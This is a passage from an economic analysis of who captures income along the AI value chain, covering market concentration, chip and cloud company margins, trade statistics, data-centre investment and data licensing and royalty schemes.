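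Akimitsu finds much higher concentration among countries than among firms. The index was about 490 in 2025 when calculated from the number of leading models each organisation released. When calculated by the developers' nationality, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the last figure rests on only 23 models. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. A buyer in Brazil or Kenya can therefore choose between many labs, which should keep prices down, but the wages and any profits from developing the models go almost entirely to two countries.

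### A map of relationships

Market shares don't show which companies depend on each other. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of supply deals, investments, partnerships and other ties between organisations. They started with 36 model developers, ran Google searches on each, month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map, released in November 2026, contains about 9,700 organisations. They analysed the 4,520 that appeared at least three times.

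Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI, but they base it on each company's share of relationships, whereas Akimitsu uses market share. On a 10,000-point scale, their index is about 540 for chips and computing, 360 for models and 260 for data.

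These scores are so much lower than Akimitsu's because a company can be indispensable without having many connections. Cen and colleagues rank TSMC first by how far upstream it is, but it isn't among their fifteen best-connected organisations. They expect concentration would look higher if they weighted companies by revenue. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The top tenth's share of relationships has grown since the end of 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, which indicates less concentration.

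The map is most complete around the big labs, because all 36 starting points are model developers. The researchers searched in English from San Francisco and could read only pages without a paywall. About 80 per cent of the relationships are each supported by a single document. A labelling contract between a lab and an outsourcing company in Nairobi seldom leads to a press release, so the map probably misses much of the data work. India is near the bottom of the upstream ranking, next to American government agencies, which suggests that it appears in English-language business news mostly as a customer.

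The extraction itself seems accurate. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 were right on every point and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four, for instance because the page no longer existed.

### Why a chokepoint can earn little

A chokepoint is a stage that others depend on and that one firm or country can close. Gallium is one of the clearest examples in the AI value chain, but its sales are small. The world produced 909 tonnes of basic gallium in 2025, which would sell for $909 million at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram. Nvidia now takes in more than that on an average day.

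Akimitsu explains the power of such a small industry by how little it adds to its customers' costs. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Suppose a chip that costs $10,000 to make contains $1 of gallium. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the chip costs $9 more, or 0.09 per cent. The chipmaker would hardly notice the increase, but it can't make the chip without gallium, so a country that cuts off the supply can stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

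Gallium producers earn so little because the possibility of competition holds the price down. Gallium's tiny share of the cost should otherwise help them, because customers who barely notice a price would put up with a higher one. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to make gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, and gallium can be recovered during refining, but they extract almost none. A study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the present gallium output. China reached its 99 per cent share by selling cheaply, and it would lose some of that share if it kept the price high for years.

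The index also does not measure competition within a country. If several Chinese companies sell gallium, competition can push the price down to roughly the cost of production, even though China's national share is close to 100 per cent. The Chinese government can make them act as one seller through export licensing. But if it bans exports for political leverage, the country loses the revenue from those sales.

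Countries that own the ore often have little market power and earn little income from it. Akimitsu calculated the concentration index for each mineral's reserves, mining and refining, and found that concentration increased at every step. For graphite, the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining. The Democratic Republic of Congo holds half the world's cobalt reserves and does 73 per cent of the mining, but China, with about 1 per cent of the reserves, does 79 per cent of the refining. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both rare earths and graphite and produces almost none of either.

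Akimitsu takes this as good news for industrial policy, since governments can build refineries but can't create ore. But new refineries need protection, because an established producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Akimitsu recommends that governments guarantee to buy the output or set a minimum price. Such a refinery would make a country's supply more secure, but the gallium example suggests that it might not earn much.

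### What the companies earn

A company's operating margin is the percentage of its sales left after production, research and administration costs, but before interest, tax and investment gains. The table shows the latest margins next to Akimitsu's index. The figures for ASML and Amazon come from their 2024 annual reports, so they don't cover most of the recent boom.

| Company | Stage | Period | Operating margin | HHI of the stage |
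|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip design | Aug–Oct 2026 | 67% | at least 7,400 |
| TSMC | Fabrication and packaging | Jul–Sep 2026 | 59% | 8,100 (packaging) |
| SK Hynix | Memory | Jul–Sep 2026 | 80% | 4,174 |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 2024 | 32% | 10,000 |
| Amazon's cloud division | Cloud computing | 2024 | 37% | 1,410 |
| Anthropic | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | −3% | about 1,150 |
| OpenAI | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | −109% (adjusted) | about 1,150 |

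Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its operating income was $77.5 billion and its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of sales. Net income is a less reliable guide to the chip business than operating income because it includes gains and losses from outside that business. In the February–April quarter, Nvidia's net income ($58.3 billion) exceeded its operating income ($53.5 billion), which is possible only if those outside gains were larger than its tax bill.

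Most of Nvidia's profit must be rent. Even if investors had put in $300 billion, a generous assumption, and required a return of 15 per cent a year, they would need about $11 billion a quarter. Nvidia made seven times that before tax. The high returns have also lasted, with an operating margin of 62 per cent in the year to January 2025 and 60 per cent in the following year. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company expects its gross margin, which deducts only production costs, to fall from about 75 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter.

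TSMC had sales of $46.7 billion and a net margin of 51 per cent, according to Park (2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. A given amount of profit at TSMC contains less rent than the same amount at Nvidia, because TSMC has to earn a return on very expensive factories, while Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips. New technology also costs TSMC money at first. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it was shipping more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

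SK Hynix, one of three suppliers in its market, has the highest margin in the table. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that its revenue rose 328 per cent from a year earlier to 104.6 trillion won and its operating profit rose 632 per cent. These growth rates imply a margin of about 47 per cent a year earlier. A shortage can explain the rise to 80 per cent, but a change in concentration can't, because the same three companies supplied high-bandwidth memory a year earlier. Dong (2026), who covered the company's earnings call for Wallstreetcn, reports that customers wanted more than twice as much as SK Hynix could supply and that its capacity was in effect sold out until 2029.

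Memory makers have gone through such booms before, and new factories have usually ended them. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, thinks the industry may now be moving to long contracts and lasting scarcity. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts fix a price range and require deposits. That makes a collapse less likely, though these are the expectations of a company at the height of a boom. Net profit, the part that belongs to shareholders, was 39.8 trillion won, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. This was less than half of the operating profit and 58 per cent lower than in the previous quarter.

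ASML had the lowest margin of the four hardware companies despite its monopoly, partly because its figures are older and partly because it also sells simpler machines that other companies make too. It has only a handful of customers for its best machines, and it needs them almost as much as they need it. A high market share shows that buyers have no alternative, but a few large buyers can still bargain hard. Amazon's cloud division, which faces far more competition, earned a slightly higher margin than ASML.

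Anthropic and OpenAI have large sales but no operating profit. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of rent. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion. Companies choose which costs to leave out of adjusted figures, often including pay in shares, so the full loss may be larger.

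Labs may have power over their customers despite these losses. A lab records most of its research spending as an expense right away, so it looks unprofitable while preparing its next model even if customers pay well above the cost of serving them. But the accounts show that labs weren't collecting rent in 2026, while their suppliers were.

Few companies that specialise in data work have shares on a stock exchange. Appen, which is listed in Australia, earned $82.8 million of its $273 million revenue in 2023 from Google, at a gross margin of 26 per cent. In January 2024 Google gave two months' notice that it was ending its contract, and Appen made a loss in both 2023 and 2024. Innodata, an American company with most of its staff in Asia, had net income of $28.7 million in 2024 on sales of $170.5 million, a margin of about 17 per cent. Appen's experience is what theory predicts for a replaceable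 supplier, but Innodata's shows that an outsourcing firm can sometimes profit from a surge in demand. Neither company discloses in its accounts how much of the money reached the annotators.

### Where $100 goes

Company accounts can give a rough idea of how one payment divides between countries. Suppose a software company in Kenya, a country that supplies data work, pays an American lab $100 for the use of its model. No company publishes every figure that the calculation needs, so several of these assumptions are guesses:

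- The lab breaks even, which is close to Anthropic's operating result.
- Of the $100, $8 goes to the American cloud companies that resell the model, which is roughly their cut of Anthropic's revenue.
- The lab spends $60 on renting computing power, $2 on data work, and $30 on staff and other costs in the United States. These three amounts are guesses.
- American cloud companies supply the computing power and keep 37 per cent of the $60 as operating profit, like Amazon's cloud division in 2024. They spend 60 per cent of the rest on servers, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the servers' share in the cost of an AI data centre, and the remainder in the United States.
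- Nvidia receives 80 per cent of what the cloud companies spend on servers. The rest goes to server assemblers and parts makers in places such as Taiwan and Mexico.
- Nvidia's production costs go to TSMC and SK Hynix in equal parts, and each of them spends 5 per cent of its revenue on ASML's machines.
- American intermediaries keep half of the data-work money, and the other half reaches companies and workers in supplier countries.
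- Any money that a company doesn't pass on to another company in the list counts as income of the country where it has its headquarters.

The cloud companies make $22.20 of profit on the $60 and have costs of $37.80, of which $22.70 is for servers and $15.10 for buildings, power and staff. Nvidia receives $18.10 of the $22.70 for servers. At its current margins, it keeps $12.10 as operating profit, spends $1.40 on research and administration, and pays $4.60 to its suppliers.

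In total, the United States receives $89.90 of the $100, and all the supplier countries together receive $1. If Kenyans do a tenth of the data work, Kenya gets back 10 cents. The first column of figures in the table gives the full division. The other two show the division when the lab loses money and when profits go to the countries where shareholders live.

| Recipient | Lab breaks even ($) | Lab runs OpenAI's losses ($) | Profits follow shareholders ($) |
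|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.9 | 78.9 | 85.1 |
| Server and parts makers, several countries | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Taiwan (TSMC) | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| South Korea (SK Hynix) | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Netherlands (ASML) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Supplier countries (data work) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Shareholders in other countries | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Rounding makes the last column add up to slightly less than $100.

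The American share hardly depends on the guess about spending on computing power. If the lab spent $40 on it and $50 on staff and other costs, the United States would receive about $93, because most of the money would stay there either way. The supplier countries' income is much more sensitive to the guess about data work. If the lab spent $10 on data work and correspondingly less on staff, they would receive $5.

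A data centre in Kenya would make the largest difference to the country. If half of the $60 went to answering users' questions and that work was done in Nairobi, up to $7.60 of the spending on buildings, power and staff would move there, though Kenya would have to import some of the equipment. The trace covers only payments to American labs, so the split would be different for a Kenyan firm that used a Chinese lab or ran an open-weight model on rented chips. The trace also leaves out what the Kenyan company gains by using the model, which could be worth far more than $100.

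### When the lab loses money

OpenAI's reported results imply that it spent about $209 for every $100 it received from customers. If it divides its spending like the lab in the example, each supplier receives slightly more than twice as much, and investors pay the extra $109. Supplier countries then get $2.10 from the same payment. Subtracting the investors' loss from the American total leaves $78.90.

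This assumes that all the investors are American, but OpenAI's shareholders include MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. If foreign investors covered a third of the loss, they would add $36 to the Kenyan customer's $100 payment, and the United States would receive about $115.

Some investors get part of their money back as suppliers. Cen and colleagues found reports of an investment relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they studied, and of a supply relationship in 39. By 2026 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. When Microsoft finances a lab that buys its cloud services, the lab's loss and the cloud's profit partly cancel out. Adding up cloud companies' profits without subtracting their losses on the labs would overstate American rents.

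The losses can't continue indefinitely. If investors stop funding them, the lab will have to charge more or spend less on computing, which would reduce income in Taiwan and South Korea as well as in the United States. If the lab eventually becomes profitable, the earlier losses will have been an investment in future American income, on which the supplier countries would have no claim.

### When profits follow shareholders

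To assign profits by shareholders' residence instead of headquarters, suppose that each company pays a fifth of its operating profit in tax at home. Suppose also that foreigners own 20 per cent of the American companies, 70 per cent of TSMC and half of SK Hynix, and that Americans hold half of the foreign-owned shares in those two Asian companies. These are round numbers, but they are close to actual ownership in recent years. (ASML's profit in the example is a few cents, so it can stay in the Netherlands.)

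When gains are assigned to the countries where shareholders live instead of where companies have their headquarters, the American share falls from $89.90 to $85.10. Taiwan and South Korea each lose about a third of what they had, and shareholders in other countries receive $6.20. Most of that $6.20 goes to rich countries with large pension funds or state investment funds, such as Canada, Japan and Norway. Kenya gains only to the extent that Kenyans own such shares, so the change makes almost no difference for most supplier countries.

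Official statistics would miss much of the $6.20. When a resident owns only a small stake in a foreign company, gross national income counts the dividends but not the profits the company retains or the money it spends buying back its own shares. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter to October 2026. Its dividend of $0.25 a share made up only about $6 billion of that, less than a tenth of its net income. A Norwegian fund that owns Nvidia shares benefits mostly through a higher share price, which is not counted in Norway's national income.

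## Trade and investment statistics

Company accounts show what a firm earns, wherever it operates. Customs and investment records are organised by country, so they include places such as Viet Nam and Mexico that have few famous AI companies but many factories. The AI value chain looks much more widely spread in these records than in the accounts of Nvidia or TSMC. But the figures measure sales and planned spending, and a country may keep only a small part of either.

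### Who exports AI hardware

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tracks a category it calls AI-enabling goods, which includes semiconductors, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other products, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*. Many of the semiconductors end up in phones and cars, so the category is much broader than equipment for AI.

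The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (March 2026) put AI-enabling goods at about 13 per cent of world goods trade in 2023 and nearly 17 per cent at the end of 2025. The value of this trade rose by 21.9 per cent in 2025, to $4.18 trillion, partly because demand for electronics recovered from its weakness in 2022 and 2023. *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026) reports that trade in AI-enabling goods was 67 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and accounted for 47 per cent of the growth in all goods trade.

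The newer figures don't continue the March series. In October the WTO's chief economist put the 2025 growth in trade in AI-enabling goods at 31 per cent and their share of trade at less than 15 per cent, according to The Point's *AI-enabling goods drive global trade growth as trade shifts across regions* (2026). The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) had estimated the trade at $2.3 trillion in 2023, but 13 per cent of that year's world trade would be about $3.1 trillion. The trade is clearly growing, but estimates of its size depend on which products are counted.

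Using the WTO's list, the World Bank finds that low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of AI-related exports in 2024. Their share was 39 per cent on a narrower list from economists at the US Federal Reserve, and just over a third on an OECD list that covers only the semiconductor supply chain. The World Bank ranks China as the largest exporter among developing countries in 2025, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. It also says that upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries each supplied almost half of the developing-country total. This is hard to reconcile with its ranking, because Viet Nam was the only one of the top five classed as lower-middle-income in 2024.

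Asia accounts for 62 per cent of trade in AI-enabling goods and North America for 16 per cent. Feng (2026) reports on the Chinese business news site Yicai that East and Southeast Asia supply most of the exports, while North America is the main buyer. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East contribute so little that the WTO doesn't report their shares of the growth separately. African ore exporters barely appear in these statistics, even though the hardware contains their minerals.

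### Why exports overstate the gain

Customs offices record the full price of a product each time it crosses a border, including the value of parts that have already crossed one. This double counting is large for AI servers because their parts are expensive and assembly is cheap.

Suppose an American cloud company buys a server from a plant in Mexico for $300,000. A South Korean firm makes the memory, which it ships to Taiwan and sells to Nvidia for $30,000. A Taiwanese firm makes the processors, joins them to the memory and charges Nvidia $40,000 for this work. Nvidia sells the finished modules to the Mexican plant for $240,000, and they are shipped there directly from Taiwan. Chinese firms supply the other parts for $45,000. For simplicity, the Korean, Taiwanese and Chinese firms buy no foreign inputs.

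| Country | Exports recorded by customs ($) | Value added ($) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| China | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Taiwan | 240,000 | 40,000 |
| Mexico | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| United States | 0 | 170,000 |
| Total | 615,000 | 300,000 |

Customs offices record $615,000 of exports for a server worth $300,000. Mexico is the largest exporter but adds the least value, $15,000. If a Taiwanese company owns the plant, Mexico's national income rises by less than that, because the profit goes to Taiwan. The United States exports nothing but receives more than half the value, because Nvidia is paid for designing the processors.

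American statisticians miss this $170,000 too, as Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* explains. They calculate GDP by adding domestic spending and exports and subtracting imports. The cloud company's purchase adds $300,000 to spending, and importing the server subtracts $300,000. This would be correct if they also counted Nvidia's contribution as an export, but they don't. National accounts can therefore credit value to the wrong country, though less often than customs records do.

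Economists first made this point about consumer electronics. In Kaplinsky's figures, China added $6.50 of the iPhone 4's $179 export price, or less than 4 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent Mexico keeps of the hypothetical server. Such breakdowns follow a single product, so they depend on guesses about what each supplier charges. Value-added trade statistics cover whole economies, using tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other to trace a product's value back to its origin. These tables are published with a delay and use industry averages, which can hide the difference between assembling an AI server and assembling a television.

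Gross exports also magnify price rises. If the Korean memory doubles in price to $60,000 and every later seller passes on the increase, recorded exports rise by $30,000 each in South Korea, Taiwan and Mexico, but only South Korea earns more. Mexico's exports are 10 per cent higher, but its workers and factory owners receive the same amount as before.

Something like this probably happened in 2026, when the memory maker SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) reports that world goods trade grew by 15 per cent in value but only 3.5 per cent in volume in the first half of the year. The WTO attributes the gap to higher energy prices and strong demand for AI-enabling goods. It isn't clear from these totals how much of the 67 per cent growth came from higher prices.

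Rerouted trade raises a similar problem. American imports from China fell by 29 per cent in 2025, while imports from Viet Nam, Thailand, Taiwan and India rose, and many of these economies bought more from China. A Vietnamese factory that puts Chinese parts in a new case can record the same exports as one that makes the parts itself. Value-added research cited by the WTO suggests that such indirect trade has replaced only a small share of the lost direct trade between China and the United States, but its data end in 2024, before the steepest part of the fall.

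### How much Taiwan keeps

Taiwan's trade surplus (exports minus imports) nearly doubled to $157 billion in 2025, according to ING's *Taiwan's 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026). A surplus can be far higher than what a country earns from exporting when the export price includes another country's design work. In the server example, Taiwan exports $240,000 and imports $30,000, a surplus of $210,000, but it earns only $40,000. Otherwise, a surplus is normally a cautious estimate of those earnings, because it subtracts all imports, including those that people consume at home.

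National accounts are better evidence, because GDP is meant to count only the value added in Taiwan. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news, reports that the statistics office forecasts growth of 9.64 per cent for 2026, the fastest in 16 years, with exports of $894.5 billion. Taipei Times (2026) reports that domestic demand contributed only 0.77 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, so net exports must have supplied the rest. Some of the export income went back abroad, since imports of chipmaking machinery rose by almost 24 per cent. GDP also includes profits that belong to TSMC's many foreign shareholders.

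Taiwan keeps much more of the gains from AI than an assembly country would, but they reach only part of its economy. Taiwan's exports other than semiconductors and AI servers have fallen by 40 per cent since 2022, according to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*. Makers of machinery, metals and chemicals are losing sales to Chinese competitors and struggle to match the wages that chip firms offer. The Chinese competition would have hurt them without the AI boom, but the boom itself causes the wage pressure, which makes Taiwan's net gain smaller than the value added in its chip plants.

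Countries inside the chain also have more to lose if AI spending falls. Oxford Economics' *How trade shapes the winners and losers of AI boom* (2026) compares a boom in AI investment with a downturn, using a model of trade in more than 1,200 commodities. In the model, trade changes more in countries along the chain, from raw materials to final production, than in countries with little industry. A Mexican assembly plant could therefore lay off its staff in a downturn even though it earned little from the boom.

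### Sales that don't pass through customs

Model licences, cloud computing and data work are services, so they don't appear in statistics on goods. World exports of computer services were worth about $1.22 trillion in 2025, more than double their value in 2019. Feng reports year-on-year growth of 18 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 12 per cent in the second. The United States is the largest importer of semiconductors and servers, so it looks like the chain's main customer in goods statistics, but it is also the largest exporter of AI-related services.

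Official trade categories don't separate AI services from other computer services, most of which have nothing to do with AI models. The WTO has tried to estimate exports of AI-enabled services, meaning those produced with the help of AI, by combining trade records with surveys of which firms use it. By this method, the European Union's exports of these services rose from $230 billion in 2022 to over $525 billion in 2024. The estimate is based on how many exporters use AI and how much they sell. It doesn't measure how much of their income is due to AI, and they may earn none of that income from selling AI.

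Data work is even harder to find in trade statistics. Europe, Asia and North America supply 94 per cent of services exported over computer networks, which leaves about 6 per cent for the rest of the world. A Kenyan outsourcing company's annotation contract falls within that 6 per cent, mixed with accounting and call centres. Payments from a foreign platform to a freelancer's digital wallet may not be recorded at all. Trade statistics are therefore of little use for judging what supplier countries earn from labelling.

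### What the investment figures measure

Data-centre projects made up more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment in 2025 and were worth over $270 billion, according to *Global FDI up 14% in 2025*, from the United Nations trade and development agency (UNCTAD). France, the United States and South Korea attracted the most.

Greenfield investment data record announced projects, not money that has arrived. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) explains that the data include estimates of what companies will spend in later years. Some projects shrink or never start. A single announcement can also dominate a country's total. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced a $40.6 billion data-centre project in Brazil, which was 59 per cent of all the greenfield investment announced there that year. Alphabet's $14.5 billion data centre in India was the largest project announced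 in developing Asia.

In 2025, companies announced $123 billion of greenfield projects in developing economies in telecommunications and information services, a category that includes data centres. Only $1.2 billion of that, or 1 per cent, was for the least developed countries.

Investment in factories is similarly concentrated. Announced investment in semiconductor plants rose by 11 per cent in 2025 to $138 billion, including a $4.5 billion project in Viet Nam by the American packaging firm Amkor. It fell by nearly 40 per cent in the rest of the electronics industry and by 29 per cent in textiles, clothing and leather. Poorer countries have often entered global value chains through these industries. UNCTAD attributes the weakness in manufacturing to uncertainty about trade policy, so the AI boom may not have caused these declines, but it hides them in the totals.

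### What a data centre leaves in its host country

Much of the $40.6 billion headline figure for ByteDance's project in Brazil could go to foreign suppliers. The WTO cites estimates that imports make up 70 to 90 per cent of spending on computer equipment and AI investment, but less than 2 per cent of spending on construction. If the 70 to 90 per cent range applied to the whole project, foreign suppliers would receive between $28 billion and $37 billion, and $4 billion to $12 billion would stay in Brazil. The range comes largely from studies of the United States, so it is only a rough guide to Brazil.

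Once the centre is running, the host's income comes from wages, taxes and the sale of electricity. The hypothetical data centre in the first section had revenue of $100 million a year, of which the host received $5 million in wages and $6 million in profit tax. Suppose that local firms and workers also earned $40 million from building it, and that the power company earns $2 million a year above the cost of supplying the electricity. The second column of figures assumes that the government attracted the centre with incentives. It collects no profit tax for ten years, and the power company charges $3 million a year less.

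| Host's income over ten years | Normal terms ($ million) | With incentives ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 40 | 40 |
| Wages of permanent staff | 50 | 50 |
| Profit tax | 60 | 0 |
| Power company's margin | 20 | −10 |
| Total | 170 | 80 |

The centre's revenue over the same period is $1 billion, so the host country keeps 17 per cent of it on normal terms and 8 per cent with incentives, not counting smaller local purchases such as repairs.

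These totals are still too high, because most builders and technicians would have found other work. If they would have earned 70 per cent as much elsewhere, the gain from construction and wages falls from $90 million to $27 million. The host's total is then $107 million on normal terms and $17 million with incentives.

Whether the incentives were a mistake depends on what the company would have done without them. If it would have come anyway, the incentives cost the government $60 million in tax and the power company $30 million in revenue. If it would have gone to a neighbouring country, the choice was between $17 million and nothing. Governments that bid against each other can give up nearly the whole gain, much as competing annotation companies bid down the price of labels. UNCTAD warns against competing through large subsidies that many countries can't sustain.

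A data centre could still be worth more to its host than calculated here, for example if its engineers later start companies or local firms get computing power they could not have bought abroad. UNCTAD's January report finds that data-centre investments "generate limited spillovers" and advises governments to link them to training and local innovation. The table also leaves out costs to other electricity users. The World Bank reports that large data-centre investments in Brazil, Malaysia, India, Thailand and China are already affecting energy prices. Even a small price rise for millions of households can add up to a loss larger than the host's gain.

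### Application firms and users

Developing countries also take part in the chain through firms that build products on existing models. The World Bank used a language model to classify roughly 3,600 AI businesses in low- and middle-income countries by their business descriptions, and most were of this kind. Another 303 provided infrastructure such as data centres or computer components, and 111 offered support services to other firms.

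The count gives a two-person start-up the same weight as a company with a thousand employees, and firms may describe themselves flatteringly. It also doesn't measure income. An application firm's purchase of model access is an import of services, so its country keeps only what customers pay above the cost of that access and other foreign inputs. That margin depends on how many rivals the firm has and how many labs it can choose from.

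Countries that sell into the AI value chain might also benefit most from using AI. The World Bank compares the 20 countries with the most ChatGPT users per internet user with the 20 largest exporters of AI-enabling goods in 2024. Eight countries are on both lists: Belgium, Canada, China, the Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The World Bank calls the overlap substantial.

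The overlap between the exporter and adoption lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Rich countries tend to export more high-technology goods and to use more software, whether or not one causes the other. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 60 richest countries would share about seven countries. China is on the adoption list only because the World Bank estimated its use of other chatbots, since few people there use ChatGPT. The exporter list includes Thailand and Indonesia but omits Taiwan, as well as Malaysia and Viet Nam, which the World Bank ranks ahead of Thailand in 2025. Adding these three would push other countries off the list and could change the overlap.

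Mexico, Thailand and Indonesia are among the largest exporters of AI hardware but not among the heaviest users of ChatGPT, so making the hardware doesn't automatically lead to wide use of AI. Iceland, Estonia and New Zealand use ChatGPT heavily without being major exporters, so a country can apparently adopt AI without a place in the hardware chain. However, all the countries that have done so on this measure are rich.

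## Licences, prices and tax rules for data and models

Trade statistics capture little of the data that leaves a country to train AI models, because developers take most of it without paying. Developers then sell access to the finished models back to that country. Often the people who supply the data also use the models. For example, when an Indian student uses an American lab's free chatbot, the lab can usually train its next model on her conversations unless she changes the settings. Contracts, copyright law and price lists determine what each side pays, and tax law determines which governments get a share.

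### How developers obtain data

Most training data come from scraping, in which a program copies web pages in bulk. If an owner objects, the developer relies on an exception to copyright. In the United States this is fair use, which judges decide case by case. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. The European Union lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. A country's copyright law covers only copying done within its borders, so a lab can copy works where the law is mildest. A stricter country can then enforce its rules only through the lab's sales in that country.

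People who post on a social network normally accept terms of service that let the company reuse their posts. The company may train its own model on them or sell them to a lab. Governments can limit this through privacy law. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier way to refuse, which gave Brazilians some control but no income.

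Developers buy licences mainly for material that they can't easily scrape or whose owners might sue. The fee covers clean files and legal safety as well as the text or images.

A developer or donor can commission data that don't exist yet. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation. That is about $240 an hour, if the grant covered the whole cost. The grant was equal to less than 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

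### Who gets paid for data

Most licence fees are secret. The figures below come from Reddit's 2024 share prospectus and from reports in the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and The Bookseller.

| Seller | Home country | Buyer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | United States | Google and others | $203 million over two to three years |
| News Corp | United States | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
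| Shutterstock | United States | Several AI developers | $104 million in 2023 |
| Informa, owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis | United Kingdom | Microsoft and others | About $75 million in 2024 |

Together these contracts were worth about $300 million a year. Anthropic's foreign customers paid it that much every five days in the third quarter of 2026, if a third of its revenue still came from outside the United States, as in 2025. The table misses many contracts, but all four sellers listed are in rich countries with large AI industries.

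Licence fees don't necessarily reach the people who made the material. Reddit's users, who live all over the world, have no claim on the fees it receives. Academic authors often sign their copyright over to the publisher, so a Nigerian biologist's article may earn money for a British company. Book authors do better, as when HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence, half of what the AI company paid.

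The largest known payment came from a lawsuit over the pirated books, which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles. To qualify, a book needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. A novel published only in Lagos or Dhaka would rarely have one, even if it was in the pirate library.

### Royalties in India and Brazil

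In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's industry ministry proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Owners could not refuse. Every developer would owe a fixed share of its global gross revenue once it began to earn money from the model, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. A central body would collect the money and pay owners who had registered their works.

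The committee didn't set a rate, but a rough calculation shows how much a royalty might raise. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. A royalty of 1 per cent of this revenue would bring India $1.08 billion a year. If five million people and firms registered works, the average payment would be about $216. But the training data also includes writing from many other countries, and if 50 countries each charged 1 per cent of global revenue, the labs would owe half their revenue. A 1 per cent royalty on sales inside India would avoid this problem but raise much less. If Indians accounted for 3 per cent of the two labs' revenue, it would raise about $32 million a year, or $6.50 per registered owner.

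CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, objects that a charge on global revenue, unrelated to how much Indian material a developer used, is a disguised digital services tax that falls mainly on American companies. The law professor Arul George Scaria also thinks the scheme is closer to a tax than to a licence, because other compulsory licences cover acts that would otherwise infringe copyright, such as playing a song on the radio. The committee never established that training infringes Indian law. If training doesn't infringe, owners would receive money for something they had no right to prevent.

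Scaria also expects large music labels and publishers to collect most of the royalties, and suggests an explicit AI tax whose revenue could go to everyone. In *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), the research group Open Future likes the idea of charging for a model's commercial use instead of requiring permission to train, but similarly objects that the scheme pays only copyright owners. A farmer whose harvest records were used to train a model would get nothing, because copyright rarely covers bare facts.

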